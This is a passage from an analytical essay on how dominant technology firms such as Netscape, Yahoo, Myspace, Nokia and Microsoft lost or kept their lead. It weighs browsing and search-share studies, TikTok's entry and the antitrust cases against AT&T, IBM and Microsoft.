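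Slivka blames Microsoft's decision to put defending Windows ahead of the web. Microsoft released its last browser for Apple's Macintosh in 2003 and never made Internet Explorer for the iPhone or Android. Slivka had left the company by 2000, so he did not see these decisions from the inside. Internet Explorer's absence from these platforms helps explain why it never recovered, but explains the start of its decline less well, because the browser had already been losing users for three years when the iPhone appeared.

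### AltaVista, Yahoo and Google

No search engine of the 1990s had as large a share as either of the two browsers. Yahoo, which began as a directory compiled by people, reached around 34 percent of search users in August 1997, according to Bourne. AltaVista, which searched the text of web pages automatically, came out of research at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in 1995. By an often-repeated figure, AltaVista had 17 percent of users in 2000 and Google had 7 percent (Tom's Hardware, *Search pioneer AltaVista's star shone bright with a clean and minimal UI*).

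When Google took the lead depends on whether searches are credited to the site where people made them or to the company that supplied the results. Bourne reproduces figures for 2001 in which Yahoo had 36.5 percent of searches and Google had 12 percent. But Yahoo had agreed in June 2000 to use Google's results, so Google was already answering almost half of all searches. *Search Beyond Google*, in MIT Technology Review, reported that Google answered 77 percent of American searches by August 2003, including those made at Yahoo and AOL.

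Google's advantage was its ranking method, which brought useful pages to the top of the list by judging each page by how many others linked to it. The size of its index had little to do with its success. In July 1999, AltaVista covered 15.5 percent of the web and Google only 7.8 percent, according to a comparison quoted in Technologizer's *How Long Did It Take for the World to Identify Google* (2009). Computational Complexity (2013), a blog on theoretical computer science, concluded that a lot of data is of little use without algorithms to find the important parts.

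AltaVista and Yahoo both made it easier for Google to displace them. AltaVista changed owners four times and turned its plain search page into a portal crowded with other services. A post on SmartData Collective repeats the accusation that AltaVista spent $100 million on brand advertising and nothing on improving search, but argues that this gives Google's invention too little credit. Yahoo put Google's search box on its own pages, which Newsweek's *Searching For The Best Engine* (2007) called "a stunning lack of foresight".

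Users had almost nothing to lose by switching search engines. They could try a new one on a single question and go back, and they did not need their friends to switch too. Yahoo also survived the loss of search rather well. In *Web's Missing Links*, the historian Thomas Haigh still counted it among the four most visited sites in the world, alongside Google.

### AOL's two businesses

AOL connected American households to the Internet by telephone line. The court in the Microsoft case called it "the largest and most important" access provider, which was why Microsoft wanted its help against Netscape. Broadband then made dial-up obsolete, and this change in access technology explains AOL's decline more completely than it explains any other case in the group. Cable and telephone companies owned the new lines and could sell access directly, so AOL's large customer base gave it no control over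 broadband.

AOL also ran an instant-messaging service, AIM, which had an estimated 90 percent of its market around 2000. Messaging has strong network effects, which protected AOL for a while. Microsoft, Yahoo and two smaller firms launched rival services, but the market still tipped towards AIM. More than 40 companies asked the federal communications regulator to press AOL to open its network.

Bourne attributes AIM's decline to new forms of competition, including Myspace's messenger, Facebook Chat from 2008, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage. He does not say when AIM lost its lead. Some of these rivals could overcome the problem that had defeated earlier ones because they could start with a network that AOL did not control. Facebook already had its users' lists of friends, and phone-based services could use the numbers people had stored.

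### Myspace and Facebook

The media company News Corp bought Myspace for $580 million in 2005, and in June 2006 Myspace was the most visited site in the United States, ahead of Google. About two years later, Myspace had nearly three quarters of social networking traffic, according to Hitwise. By May 2009, Facebook had passed it in American visitors.

Myspace's American audience was still growing when Facebook overtook it worldwide, and it peaked at 75.9 million monthly visitors in December 2008. At that stage, Myspace was falling behind more because new users were choosing Facebook than because existing users were leaving.

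*Dynamic Competition in Online Platforms* (2017), a British government study by BEIS, recounts how Facebook began at Harvard, spread to other universities, and opened to the public in 2006. A network for one university is useful once most of its students have joined, even if nobody else has. Facebook later added a tool that found new members' friends through their email address books, which helped make the site useful to the wider public too. Myspace was under pressure to earn money, which may explain the cluttered advertising that Bourne partly blames for its decline. Its monthly revenue rose from about $1 million to $50 million within 15 months of the takeover. The change from computers to phones played no part in Facebook overtaking Myspace, since people mainly used both sites on computers at the time.

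### Nokia, BlackBerry and the smartphone

Nokia lost its lead in smartphones within about four years of the iPhone's release in June 2007. It reported that it sold 40 percent of the world's mobile phones that year, and more than half of the world's smartphones. In the last quarter of 2009 it still had 38.6 percent of smartphone sales, against 16.1 percent for Apple and 3.3 percent for Samsung. By the first quarter of 2012 Nokia had 8.2 percent, and Apple and Samsung together had 53.3 percent.

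Nokia launched one of the first smartphones in the 1990s and built prototypes with touchscreens and Internet access. But its strength was in hardware, and it recognised too late how much buyers would care about apps. Its huge production runs lowered the cost of its phones, but people no longer wanted them. BlackBerry, whose phones had physical keyboards and were popular with businesses for email, also lost its place to the iPhone and Android.

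Microsoft could have displaced them. Slivka says its Windows division held the mobile team back, because phone makers would pay only about $10 for an operating system, while computer makers paid more than $100 for Windows. Computer makers might also have switched to a good mobile system at the lower price. If he is right, this is an example of Arrow's replacement effect within one company, and it left the market to Google, which had no such sales to protect.

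### The cases compared

The table lists the main causes in each case, in rough order of importance. "Technology shift" means a new kind of device or a new way of connecting to the Internet.

| Who lost to whom | Peak share | Source of the figure | Time from peak to loss of the lead | Causes | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape to Internet Explorer | Over 80% of browser use, January 1996 | Microsoft estimates cited by the court | Under 3 years | Bundling and distribution, once the product was as good | A giant from another market |
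| Internet Explorer to Firefox and Chrome | Over 95% in the US, 2002–04 | CRN | About 8 years | Own errors, better product, distribution | A non-profit at first, then a giant from another market |
| AltaVista to Google | 17% of users, 2000 | Tom's Hardware | A year or two | Better product, own errors | A start-up |
| Yahoo's search to Google | 36.5%, 2001 | Bourne | At most 2 years | Better product, own errors | A start-up |
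| AOL's access business to broadband | Largest US provider, late 1990s | The court | Gradual | Technology shift | Giants from other markets |
| AOL's messaging to many rivals | About 90%, around 2000 | Bourne | Gradual | Better product, technology shift | Start-ups and giants |
| Myspace to Facebook | 73.4% of US traffic, early 2008 | Hitwise | About a year | Better product, own errors | A start-up |
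| Nokia to Apple and Android | 40% of all phones, 2007 | Nokia | About 4 years | Technology shift, better product, own errors | Giants from other markets |

A new device or connection was decisive in the decline of AOL's access business and of Nokia, and it helped AIM's later rivals. In the other cases, the challenger won on the same computers and the same Internet as the incumbent, so a leader can fall without a change of platform. In each of those cases, though, trying the rival product cost users little or nothing.

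Start-ups beat the leaders in search and social networking, but in browsers, phones and Internet access, the firms that took over were mostly giants from neighbouring markets. When a giant displaces a leader, power over computing can become more concentrated, as it did when Microsoft displaced Netscape. A young company lost its only important market to a firm that already controlled the operating system on most personal computers.

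Internet Explorer had the highest share in the table, and its eight years gave Microsoft more time to correct its mistakes than any other firm had. It still lost to a challenger with both a better product and its own distribution channel.

### The British study of five markets

Britain's business department, BEIS, wanted evidence from more than a few famous cases, so it commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics to study search engines, short-term accommodation, music, car insurance comparison sites and social networks. The researchers wrote a short history of each market and interviewed firms. For every market except search engines, they also analysed Google search trends from 2004 onwards and web traffic from March 2013 to January 2016. They excluded search engines from this analysis because search data are weak evidence about search engines themselves and the traffic series was short.

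BEIS found that entry was common and often changed the market. Airbnb rose from sixth to second among accommodation sites in under three years, and Spotify from tenth to second among music sites. Over the longer period, Confused.com went from the most searched-for of five large insurance comparison sites to the least, while a site founded in 2006 took first place. On its publication page, BEIS says the research "generally finds evidence of positive competitive outcomes", even in markets that look concentrated.

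The study's traffic tables also show that the site ranked first in each of the four markets in March 2013 was still first in January 2016, though the study does not stress this. The leaders were Booking.com, SoundCloud, Moneysupermarket.com and Facebook, and the order below them changed. Three years is a short time, and the music ranking left out both iTunes and YouTube. Still, evidence that entrants changed a market is weaker than evidence that they displaced its leader, which is what the stories of fallen firms describe.

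Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose in three of the four markets. It fell only in social networks, which remained the most concentrated. That fall may not be real, because the study lists Instagram's site separately from Facebook's although Facebook owned both. Treating two sites with shares of *a* and *b* percent as one firm adds 2*ab* to the index. For example, if Facebook had 70 percent and Instagram 5, the index would rise by 700 points.

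The researchers also asked 100 people in Britain what they would do if various free services began to charge £5 a month. Of Google's users, 81 percent said they would find an alternative, and only 13 percent said they would probably or definitely pay. The researchers take this as a sign that Google's position is fragile. They acknowledge that the sample was far too small for precision, and the question is also a poor test. Other search engines were free, so refusing to pay for Google shows only that people thought a free substitute was good enough. It does not show whether they would leave if Google stayed free but got slightly worse, which is the more realistic danger.

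BEIS also argued that concentrated markets saw no less entry than others, since social networks had several successful newcomers while the less concentrated insurance sites had none after 2007. A comparison of so few markets is weak evidence. BEIS was more cautious about the future, writing that it "cannot exclude the possibility" that entry fades as markets mature and settle on a model that incumbents can copy well enough to keep newcomers out.

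### A list chosen by its outcome

The six case histories are flawed evidence for a general rule, since people know about these firms because they fell. Estimating how often dominant firms fall requires knowing how many there were in total. Six falls among eight dominant firms would be a rate of 75 percent, but six among sixty would be only 10 percent.

Bourne denies that he picked his examples to suit his case, and he adds Xerox, IBM and others. But adding more fallen firms does not show how often dominant firms fall, because that also depends on how many stayed dominant. He presents Facebook and Google mainly as challengers that won, although by 2019 each had led its market for about a decade or longer.

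His better reply is that observers at the time considered these firms unbeatable, using the same arguments about network effects and scale that people now use about the current giants. *Fortune* explained in 1998 how Yahoo had won the search wars. In 2006 Pai-Ling Yin, a professor at Harvard Business School, summed up the chances of Firefox and other new browsers against Internet Explorer as "Game over." In 2007 a *Guardian* columnist asked whether Myspace would ever lose its monopoly, and *Forbes* asked whether anyone could catch Nokia.

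This carries some weight, because if experts wrongly thought these leads were permanent, their confidence about other leads deserves less trust. Google's lead outlasted Myspace's, even though the *Guardian* columnist had thought Myspace was safer because users had put so much effort into their Myspace pages and could leave a search engine with one click.

But some of the evidence for what people believed is weaker than it looks. Several of the headlines were questions, and the articles on Nokia mentioned the iPhone as a wild card. The remark that AltaVista had "pretty much finished off the search market" by 1999 comes from an analyst quoted years later in MIT Technology Review, who was making a point about how quickly things change.

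The reply also has a selection problem, because Bourne collected forecasts that failed, and others came true. The economist Rufus Pollock predicted in *Is Google the Next Microsoft?* that online search would probably remain highly concentrated. Google had 79 percent of British searches in August 2007 (Pollock 2008) and 92 percent of searches worldwide in 2018, according to Bourne's own chart. Forecasts of decline have failed as well. The search expert Danny Sullivan told a conference in 2004 that "the Google monopoly that people feared is over" (InternetNews, *Search guru sees multiple engines blooming*, 2004). These forecasts suggest that experts are bad at telling which leads will last, so there is equal reason to doubt predictions of permanent dominance and predictions that a challenger will arrive.

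A fairer test would choose the dates first and then check what happened to the firms leading at each one. A witness did roughly this in evidence published by the UK Parliament (2015), telling a committee that online platforms had looked very different at every five-year point since 1995. This is only a start, because a sector can look different while the same firms lead it.

Bourne's table of the ten most valuable American companies does not select for failure, because it lists companies at fixed dates regardless of what happened to them later. Cisco, Microsoft and Intel were on the list in 2000, but only Microsoft was still there in 2010. Apple, Microsoft, Google and IBM were on it in 2010, and all but IBM were there in 2019. Turnover among these companies was high in the first decade and much lower in the second, though the sample is tiny and market value is only a rough measure of dominance.

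The other objection to the list is that many of the firms fell while their markets were still young. In a fast-growing market, a firm can lose its dominance without losing any users. Suppose a firm has 80 of the first 100 users, keeps them all, and attracts 30 percent of newcomers. If the market grows to 500 users, the firm will have 80 + 120 = 200 of them, or 40 percent. If the market grows only to 110, the same 30 percent of newcomers will leave it with 83 users, or just over 75 percent.

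This describes Netscape well. By early 1998 Internet Explorer was winning 62 percent of new Internet connections, and the court observed that as the number of users grows, a browser's total share moves towards its share of new use. The same description fits Myspace and the early search engines. Nokia led a mature market for ordinary phones, but the smartphone market that replaced it was new.

Internet Explorer is the exception, and Yin's mistaken forecast was a version of this objection. She and the economist Timothy Bresnahan had concluded that Microsoft beat Netscape through distribution, at a time when rapid growth in new computer users gave a latecomer a chance. By 2006 that growth was over. Companies had designed their websites for Internet Explorer, so other browsers worked less well, and she thought no rival could repeat what Microsoft had done. Her reasoning about distribution held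 up better than her conclusion, since Google could reach users through its own search page. Among these cases, only Internet Explorer clearly shows that a firm can lose its lead in a mature market, and Microsoft had gone five years without releasing a major new version of the browser.

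## How lasting has dominance been since the mid-2000s?

Studies of Americans' browsing list the leading services of 2008, 2013 and 2024–25. Many of the 2008 leaders were no longer among the leaders in 2013. Turnover per year was lower after that, although how much lower depends on what one counts.

### Home computers in 2008 and 2013

Boik, Greenstein and Prince (2016), in *The Empirical Economics of Online Attention*, used the tracking company Comscore's records of web use on the main home computer of 40,590 American households in 2008 and 32,750 in 2013. Smartphones, social media and online video all spread during those years, so established leaders faced many new products.

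The top five sites of 2008 had 42.5 percent of all browsing time that year, but only 20 percent in 2013. Myspace dropped from first place to outside the top twenty, while Facebook rose from eleventh to first. Chat programs such as AIM fell from over 25 percent of people's time to less than 2 percent. Social media reached 26 percent and video 16 percent.

However, the households' general habits hardly changed. They spent an average of 884 minutes a week online on these computers in 2008 and 849 in 2013, and visited about 41 different sites a week in both years. Boik and colleagues also calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of how each household divided its time among sites. It averaged 2,868 in 2008 and 2,968 in 2013, about as concentrated as time split equally among three or four sites.

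Boik and colleagues suggest that households have a fairly fixed set of "slots" of time to give to websites. If so, a newcomer has to take time from another site. That makes it harder to get started, but it also lets a successful newcomer shrink a leader quickly, as Facebook did. The study covers only one computer per household, so it does not measure how much of the lost chatting had moved to phones.

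### Desktop browsing in 2024–25

The most recent figures come from *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026). According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the researchers analysed the browsing of 4,608 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking extension. The data run from June 2024 to December 2025 and count only time when a browser tab was in the foreground. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble adults who go online with something other than a phone.

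The top ten platforms accounted for 49 percent of all browsing time, and Gmail alone accounted for 16.4 percent. Among owners, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had the largest share at 35 percent, followed by Meta with 8.9 percent, Microsoft with 5.1, Yahoo with 4.3 and Amazon with 3.0.

The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in *Change and continuity in who dominates the online attention economy*, sorted the top ten by the decade in which each began:

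- Four have roots in the 1990s and together take 9.73 percent of browsing time. They are Yahoo Mail, Google Search, Amazon and Outlook.
- Five date from the 2000s and take 39.23 percent. They are Gmail, YouTube, Facebook, Google Docs and Reddit.
- None dates from the 2010s.
- ChatGPT is the only one from the 2020s, with 1.47 percent.

These platforms are more than twenty years old on average. Nielsen concludes that fast structural change does happen online, as it did in the 1990s and 2000s, but that many incumbents have kept their positions through it.

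He describes online attention as moderately concentrated by the usual standards of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. That is true if one groups the platforms by owner, which gives an index of nearly 1,400. Alphabet's 35 percent share accounts for 1,225 of that. Treating each platform separately gives less than 600. Neither figure measures concentration in a single market, since people don't choose between checking email and watching a video the way they choose between two search engines. Alphabet's share combines strong positions in several markets.

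Some of the older platforms depend heavily on older people. Facebook accounts for 14 percent of browsing time among people aged 65 and over but only 2 percent among those under 30. Yahoo's email accounts for 9 percent of the older group's time and almost none of the younger group's. These platforms may therefore shrink slowly without suddenly losing to a rival. Google is better placed, because people under 30 spend 13 percent of their browsing time on YouTube and 9 percent on Google's document, storage and meeting tools, both more than older people do.

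These figures leave out phones, which is their most serious weakness. American adults spend 13 hours and 26 minutes with media each day, but only 1 hour and 17 minutes of that on desktop and laptop computers, according to EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026). Apptopia's *Americans now spend 6.3 hours per day on their phones* reports far more phone use. Nielsen acknowledges that the omission skews the results, because the social platforms of the 2010s were mostly phone apps. His finding that no platform from that decade reached the top ten might well not hold if phone use were counted.

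A companion study of phones is under way. In Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later*, Lazer said that TikTok is "vastly bigger on mobile". His colleague Burak Ozturan said that messaging was the largest category so far and named WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, both owned by Meta. Including phones would therefore add a newer company to the leaders and also increase the share of Meta, an older one.

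### A rough survival rate

The table shows the ten services with the most time at each date.

| Rank | 2008 | 2013 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myspace | Facebook | Gmail |
| 2 | Yahoo | YouTube | YouTube |
| 3 | Yahoo Messenger | Google | Facebook |
| 4 | AIM, version 6 | Yahoo | Google Docs, Drive and Meet |
| 5 | Google | Tumblr | Yahoo Mail |
| 6 | MSN Messenger | MSN | Outlook |
| 7 | YouTube | AOL | Google Search |
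| 8 | MSN | Craigslist | Amazon |
| 9 | AOL | Bing | ChatGPT |
| 10 | AIM, older version | eBay | Reddit |

Five of the ten leaders in 2008 were still in the top ten in 2013: Yahoo, Google, YouTube, MSN and AOL. Four of the leaders in 2013 were still there in 2024–25: Facebook, YouTube, Google and Yahoo. If *s* is the chance that a leading service keeps its place for another year, then:

2008 to 2013: *s*⁵ = 5/10, so *s* ≈ 0.87

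2013 to 2025: *s*¹² = 4/10, so *s* ≈ 0.93

A leading service's chance of dropping out each year thus roughly halved, from about 13 percent in the first period to about 7 percent in the second.

The slowdown disappears if one counts companies instead of services. Five companies owned the top ten services in 2008, and four of them still owned a top-ten service in 2013; the fifth, News Corp, had sold Myspace. Seven companies owned the top ten in 2013, and four of those still owned a top-ten service in 2024–25. A company's yearly chance of dropping out was about 4.5 percent in both periods.

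Even that result depends on one company. The newest list splits Google's services into several entries, while the older lists count everything on google.com as one. Combining them would make room for AOL, which was in twelfth place, and the later rate for companies would fall to about 3 percent. Because there are so few companies and the lists used different methods, the safest conclusion is that turnover did not speed up after 2013 and may have slowed considerably.

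A place in the top ten also falls far short of dominance. Yahoo appears in all three columns although it lost the search market to Google more than twenty years ago. Its survival reflects how long people keep an email address, and is little evidence that Yahoo has power over anyone.

### Links on Reddit and Twitter

McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity*, measured attention differently, by counting how many links posted on social media led to each website each month. They used more than 6 billion Reddit comments from December 2005 to December 2019 and 11.8 billion tweets from September 2011 to September 2019.

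On Reddit, the ten most popular sites received about 35 percent of links in 2006 and 60 percent in 2019. On Twitter, their share rose from about 50 percent in 2011 to more than 70 percent in 2019, with a dip around 2014. New kinds of service, such as ride-hailing and home-sharing, kept appearing. McCarthy and colleagues argue that each kind begins with many competitors and tends to end with one dominant company.

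McCarthy and colleagues also found that new sites were disappearing faster. Of the sites first linked to on Reddit in 2006, just under 40 percent were still receiving links five years later. For sites first linked to in 2015, the figure was just over 3 percent, although the data end slightly before the full five years. They interpret this as a sign that the web had become more hostile to young companies.

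Links measure attention imperfectly. People post many links to videos and news articles but almost none to their own inboxes, so Gmail, the largest platform by desktop time, would hardly appear. The survival figures are even weaker evidence, because half of all the sites received at most one link in a month. Most of those sites were never likely to challenge the leaders, and an increase in short-lived blogs or spam pages would lower the survival rate even if serious start-ups were doing as well as before. The growing share of the top ten is more informative, but it does not show whether the same sites stayed on top.

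The search engine Cuil is closer to a real test than the other examples. It raised more than $30 million and indexed more websites than Google, but it reached 0.2 percent of the world's search users in July 2008 and closed in 2010. AltaVista's defeat had already shown that a larger index alone did little to help a rival compete with Google.

### Google's share of search

Google's share of worldwide searches was 92 percent in 2018, and it is still above 90 percent in estimates that count only traditional search engines. A count that includes more than traditional search engines gives a lower share and shows a small decline.

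Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro carried out that count with the data firm Datos (PPC Land, 2026). It covers desktop searches during 2025 on 41 websites, including shops, social networks and AI tools. In the United States, Google's share fell from 77.14 percent in the first quarter to 73.74 percent in the fourth. Fishkin called a loss of that size unprecedented for Google.

The two kinds of estimate are consistent. In the fourth quarter, Google handled 73.74 percent of all searches and traditional search engines together handled 80.76 percent, so Google's share of traditional search was about 91 percent. Google is as dominant among search engines as it has been for years, but people now do some of their searching elsewhere.

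Part of the share Google lost went to YouTube, which Google owns. YouTube rose from 2.61 to 3.65 percent. Together the two fell from 79.75 to 77.39 percent, a loss of 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 for Google alone. Amazon gained 0.7 points and Bing 0.4. ChatGPT began the year at 1.75 percent and ended it at 2.58 or 2.86 percent (PPC Land gives both figures).

Estimates of ChatGPT's size relative to Google vary widely. Fishkin's figures imply that it handled about 4 percent as many desktop searches as Google at the end of 2025, counting a whole conversation as one search. In February 2026, the marketing software company Ahrefs put it at around 12 percent. In November, OpenAI said it had reached a fifth. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, noted that the comparison lacked a baseline and found "a messier story" in independent analyses and Alphabet's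 earnings. ChatGPT may have grown quickly over this period, but the three estimates measure different things, so they cannot show how quickly.

Google has taken this threat more seriously than Microsoft took Firefox. In Fishkin's data, about 16 percent of Google's results pages already carried AI-written summaries, and he concluded that most AI-assisted searching happens on Google. So far Google has lost some share of a growing activity, but PPC Land reports that its revenue from search and related services grew by 19 percent to $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

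### Overshadowed by a new market

Barwise and Watkins (2018) argue in *The evolution of digital dominance* that for sixty years dominant technology companies have been "eclipsed, but not displaced". In their view, a leader usually keeps its own market, but another company comes to dominate a new and larger market next to it, which is why some leaders seem to fade while keeping their customers.

Barwise and Watkins argue that challenging a dominant firm directly costs too much, whereas a challenger in a new market faces no established leader. To displace Google, for example, a rival would need to offer clearly better results, since it cannot undercut a free service. It would have to stay ahead long enough for people to change their habits, and Google would have to be unable to copy it. The rival would overtake Google in advertising only after attracting more of the most valuable users. Barwise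 and Watkins think this attempt would cost tens of billions of dollars and probably fail. Microsoft had already lost an estimated $11 billion on search by 2013.

IBM fits this pattern best. In the 1960s it led the market for mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use, and Barwise and Watkins found that it still did in 2018. By then, other companies led the markets for personal computers, phones and online services, which had grown far larger than the mainframe market.

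Microsoft fits the claim in operating systems. Windows still ran on 89 percent of personal computers in early 2018, against 8 percent for Apple's system. But phones had become more important, and Microsoft failed there repeatedly. It bought Nokia's handset business for $7.9 billion and wrote off $7.5 billion of its value fifteen months later. Microsoft did lose its dominance in browsers, to Firefox and Chrome. One can reasonably reply that the browser was never its core business, since Microsoft gave it away to protect Windows, but this limits the claim to whichever market a company cares about most.

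Google also fits this pattern so far. It has held on to traditional search, and the most likely threat comes from AI assistants, which answer questions in a different way. If they replace search engines, the result could equally be called the creation of a new market or Google's defeat in its old one. Whether a firm has been eclipsed or displaced therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the market, as does its market share.

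Myspace does not fit the pattern of lasting dominance. Facebook offered the same kind of service, and News Corp sold Myspace in 2011 for an estimated $35 million, about 6 percent of what it had paid. Barwise and Watkins partly blame News Corp's failure to invest in it. Their claim covers only "well-managed" companies, so they can treat Myspace as an exception. But almost any company looks badly managed after it has lost, so the condition is useful only if someone can judge the management before the outcome is known.

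The age of the market may explain the difference better. Myspace fell while social networking was still young, whereas IBM and Microsoft defended markets where customers had built years of work around their products.

When Microsoft became a more important company than IBM, IBM's mainframe customers gained little bargaining power, but IBM could not go on to control the whole of computing. The growth of a neighboring market therefore does little to lower an established company's prices, but it does a lot to keep that company from gaining decisive power, as long as a different company wins the new market.

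The current giants have tried to win new markets too. Google added YouTube and Android to its search business, and Facebook paid $1 billion for Instagram and $19 billion for WhatsApp. Alphabet accounts for 35 percent of Americans' desktop time, of which Google Search makes up only 2.3 percentage points. A company that keeps expanding this way can stay in the lead even when its original market is no longer the most important.

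### TikTok

TikTok is the strongest counterexample to the idea that the leaders of the mid-2000s have shut out new competitors. It also contradicts a forecast by Barwise and Watkins, who saw "no realistic prospect" of Chinese companies seriously challenging American ones abroad within a few years. They expected any company that overtook one of the giants to come, most probably, from Silicon Valley or Seattle.

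ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing-based owner, launched the short-video app Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok, its international version, in 2017. In November 2017 it agreed to buy Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, reportedly for as much as $1 billion. It merged Musical.ly into TikTok in August 2018, which gave TikTok an existing American audience. ByteDance reportedly spent nearly $1 billion on advertising in 2018, much of it on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. TikTok announced in September 2021 that it had a billion monthly users.

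TikTok's design also helped. Facebook's main protection against rivals was that people's friends were already there. TikTok chooses videos mostly by what a person has watched before, and most come from strangers, so a new user can enjoy the app without knowing anyone on it. People could also use TikTok alongside Facebook or Instagram.

The older companies have kept much of their audience. Apptopia found that in 2026 TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were the four social apps with above-average daily time per user on American phones. Alphabet or Meta owns all but TikTok. Both companies copied TikTok's short-video format, Alphabet with YouTube Shorts and Meta with Instagram Reels. TikTok has still become a serious competitor for people's time, which helped Meta defeat the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

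Buying Musical.ly and advertising for a single year cost nearly $2 billion, if the reports are right, not counting staff or computers. ByteDance could afford this because it already earned billions from advertising in its Chinese apps and had wealthy investors such as SoftBank. It had also grown up in China, where the government blocks Facebook and Google, and Barwise and Watkins list protection from foreign competition among the advantages of Chinese technology companies. TikTok's entry was therefore more like Google's entry into browsers than like Facebook's entry, because a company used a large income from one protected or dominant position to attack another company's position.

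## Did competition do this alone, or with help from antitrust law and open standards?

The leaders that fell in browsers, search and social networking all lost customers to rivals, but those rivals had help from governments. They used a network that governments had paid for and reached many of their customers over telephone lines that regulators had opened. Google also grew while Microsoft faced antitrust action in court. If the challengers needed that help, their success is weaker evidence of what competition achieves alone.

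### A network without an owner

The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, from 1969. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basis of TCP/IP, the rules different networks use to exchange data, and anyone could build equipment or software that followed them. The National Science Foundation funded a national backbone network from the mid-1980s until 1995, when commercial networks took over. In 1993 the European physics laboratory CERN, where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, put the web's software in the public domain.

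Some of the best-known challengers came out of publicly funded work. Programmers who had written the Mosaic browser at a university centre in Illinois later built Netscape's browser, and Microsoft based the first Internet Explorer on licensed Mosaic code. A National Science Foundation project supported some of the Stanford research that led to Google. None of these firms needed a network owner's permission to offer its product to the public.

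Being free also helped the web. Gopher, a rival system for finding documents on the Internet, was well ahead of the web in early 1993, when the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge for some uses of its Gopher software. Developers moved to the web soon afterwards. The fees only partly explain this move, because web pages could also show pictures and link to one another from within their text.

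AOL is a useful test because it ran both an open service and a closed one. Its email followed a public standard, which let its customers write to anyone and prevented a monopoly in email. Its instant messenger was closed and came to dominate its market. When AOL merged with Time Warner in 2001, regulators barred it from offering advanced services such as video messaging until it opened its network to rivals, but they lifted the condition in 2003, when the basic service was still closed. Competition eventually ended AOL's messaging monopoly without an open standard, though it took years.

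In the early 1990s, private firms such as CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL ran closed online services, and they connected to the Internet because their customers wanted what was already on it. Private firms might eventually have built an open network themselves.

### Plugging into the telephone network

AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone system, long forbade customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. In the 1950s it opposed the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private, until an appeals court ruled against the company. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission allowed customers to connect the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to telephone calls. AT&T then required other firms' devices to connect through a protective box that it rented out. The commission replaced the box with technical standards in the later 1970s, and from then on anyone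 could sell a modem that plugged into the wall.

The commission also decided not to regulate data services like telephone companies, and in 1983 it exempted them from the per-minute charges that long-distance carriers paid to local networks. Most Americans could therefore stay online for the price of a local call, which often cost nothing extra. Thousands of Internet providers opened during the 1990s.

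Cable broadband developed under different rules. In 2002 the commission decided that cable companies did not have to share their lines with independent providers, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2005. Most of the independents disappeared. Broadband had ended AOL's dominance, but it left many households with only one or two companies to choose from. Defenders of the decision reply that cable companies would have invested less in lines they had to share. They may be right, but entry was still easy where the rules required access and rare elsewhere.

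### The cases against AT&T and IBM

The first of AT&T's two major postwar antitrust cases ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly but agreed to stay out of other businesses, including computing, and to license its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that later inventions building on those patents increased by 17 percent over the next five years, mainly because of young and small companies. But such inventions did not increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T still bought from its own manufacturer. The decree helped newcomers in markets where AT&T did not operate, but it did not help companies compete with AT&T.

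The second case, filed in 1974, led to AT&T's breakup in 1984, which separated long-distance service from the local companies. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent that year to less than half by the late 1990s. This competition needed both new technology and the law. Microwave let a rival such as MCI send calls without laying cable across the country, but MCI still needed AT&T's local wires to reach customers' homes, and it got access on workable terms only through regulators and courts.

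The effect of the IBM case is harder to establish. The government sued in January 1969, and in June IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its computers instead of including it in the price. Independent software firms then no longer had to compete with a free product. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced the decision, because the cost of writing software was also rising. There is a similar dispute about IBM's 1981 personal computer. IBM bought the operating system from Microsoft and let Microsoft sell it to others. Fear of another antitrust case may have made IBM less insistent on control, but it was also in a hurry, and using other firms' parts got it to market faster. The government dropped the case in January 1982, after thirteen years, saying it was without merit.

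ITIF's view that changing technology weakened both companies therefore fits IBM better than AT&T. Crandall and Hazlett (2022) are more sceptical of antitrust. In *Antitrust Reform in the Digital Era*, they cite earlier work by Crandall that found antitrust enforcement generally ineffective. They also argue that lax enforcement is a doubtful explanation for rising concentration in the United States, because concentration has also risen in Europe, where governments intervene more. But their European figures cover whole economies, and a policy could fail to lower average concentration while still giving one important entrant access to a network it needed.

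### United States v. Microsoft

In the late 1990s Windows ran on about 95 percent of personal computers with Intel-type processors. People bought it because tens of thousands of programs worked on it, and programmers wrote for it because people had it. The trial court called this the applications barrier to entry. Netscape's browser and Sun Microsystems' Java programming language threatened this barrier because programmers could write for them instead, and the programs would run on any operating system. Microsoft worried less about losing browser users, who paid it nothing, than about people no longer needing Windows to run their programs.

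Besides its deals with computer makers and AOL, Microsoft threatened to cancel the Macintosh version of Office unless Apple favoured Internet Explorer. It made the browser hard to remove from Windows. It also gave programmers Java tools whose output worked properly only on Windows, and let them believe it would work properly on other systems too.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against the company in April 2000, and in June he ordered it to split in two, with one company for Windows and one for its other products. A year later seven appeals judges unanimously upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. They rejected the finding that it had tried to monopolise browsers and sent the question of bundling back to the lower court. They also cancelled the breakup, partly because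 Jackson had given interviews about the case while he was still hearing it.

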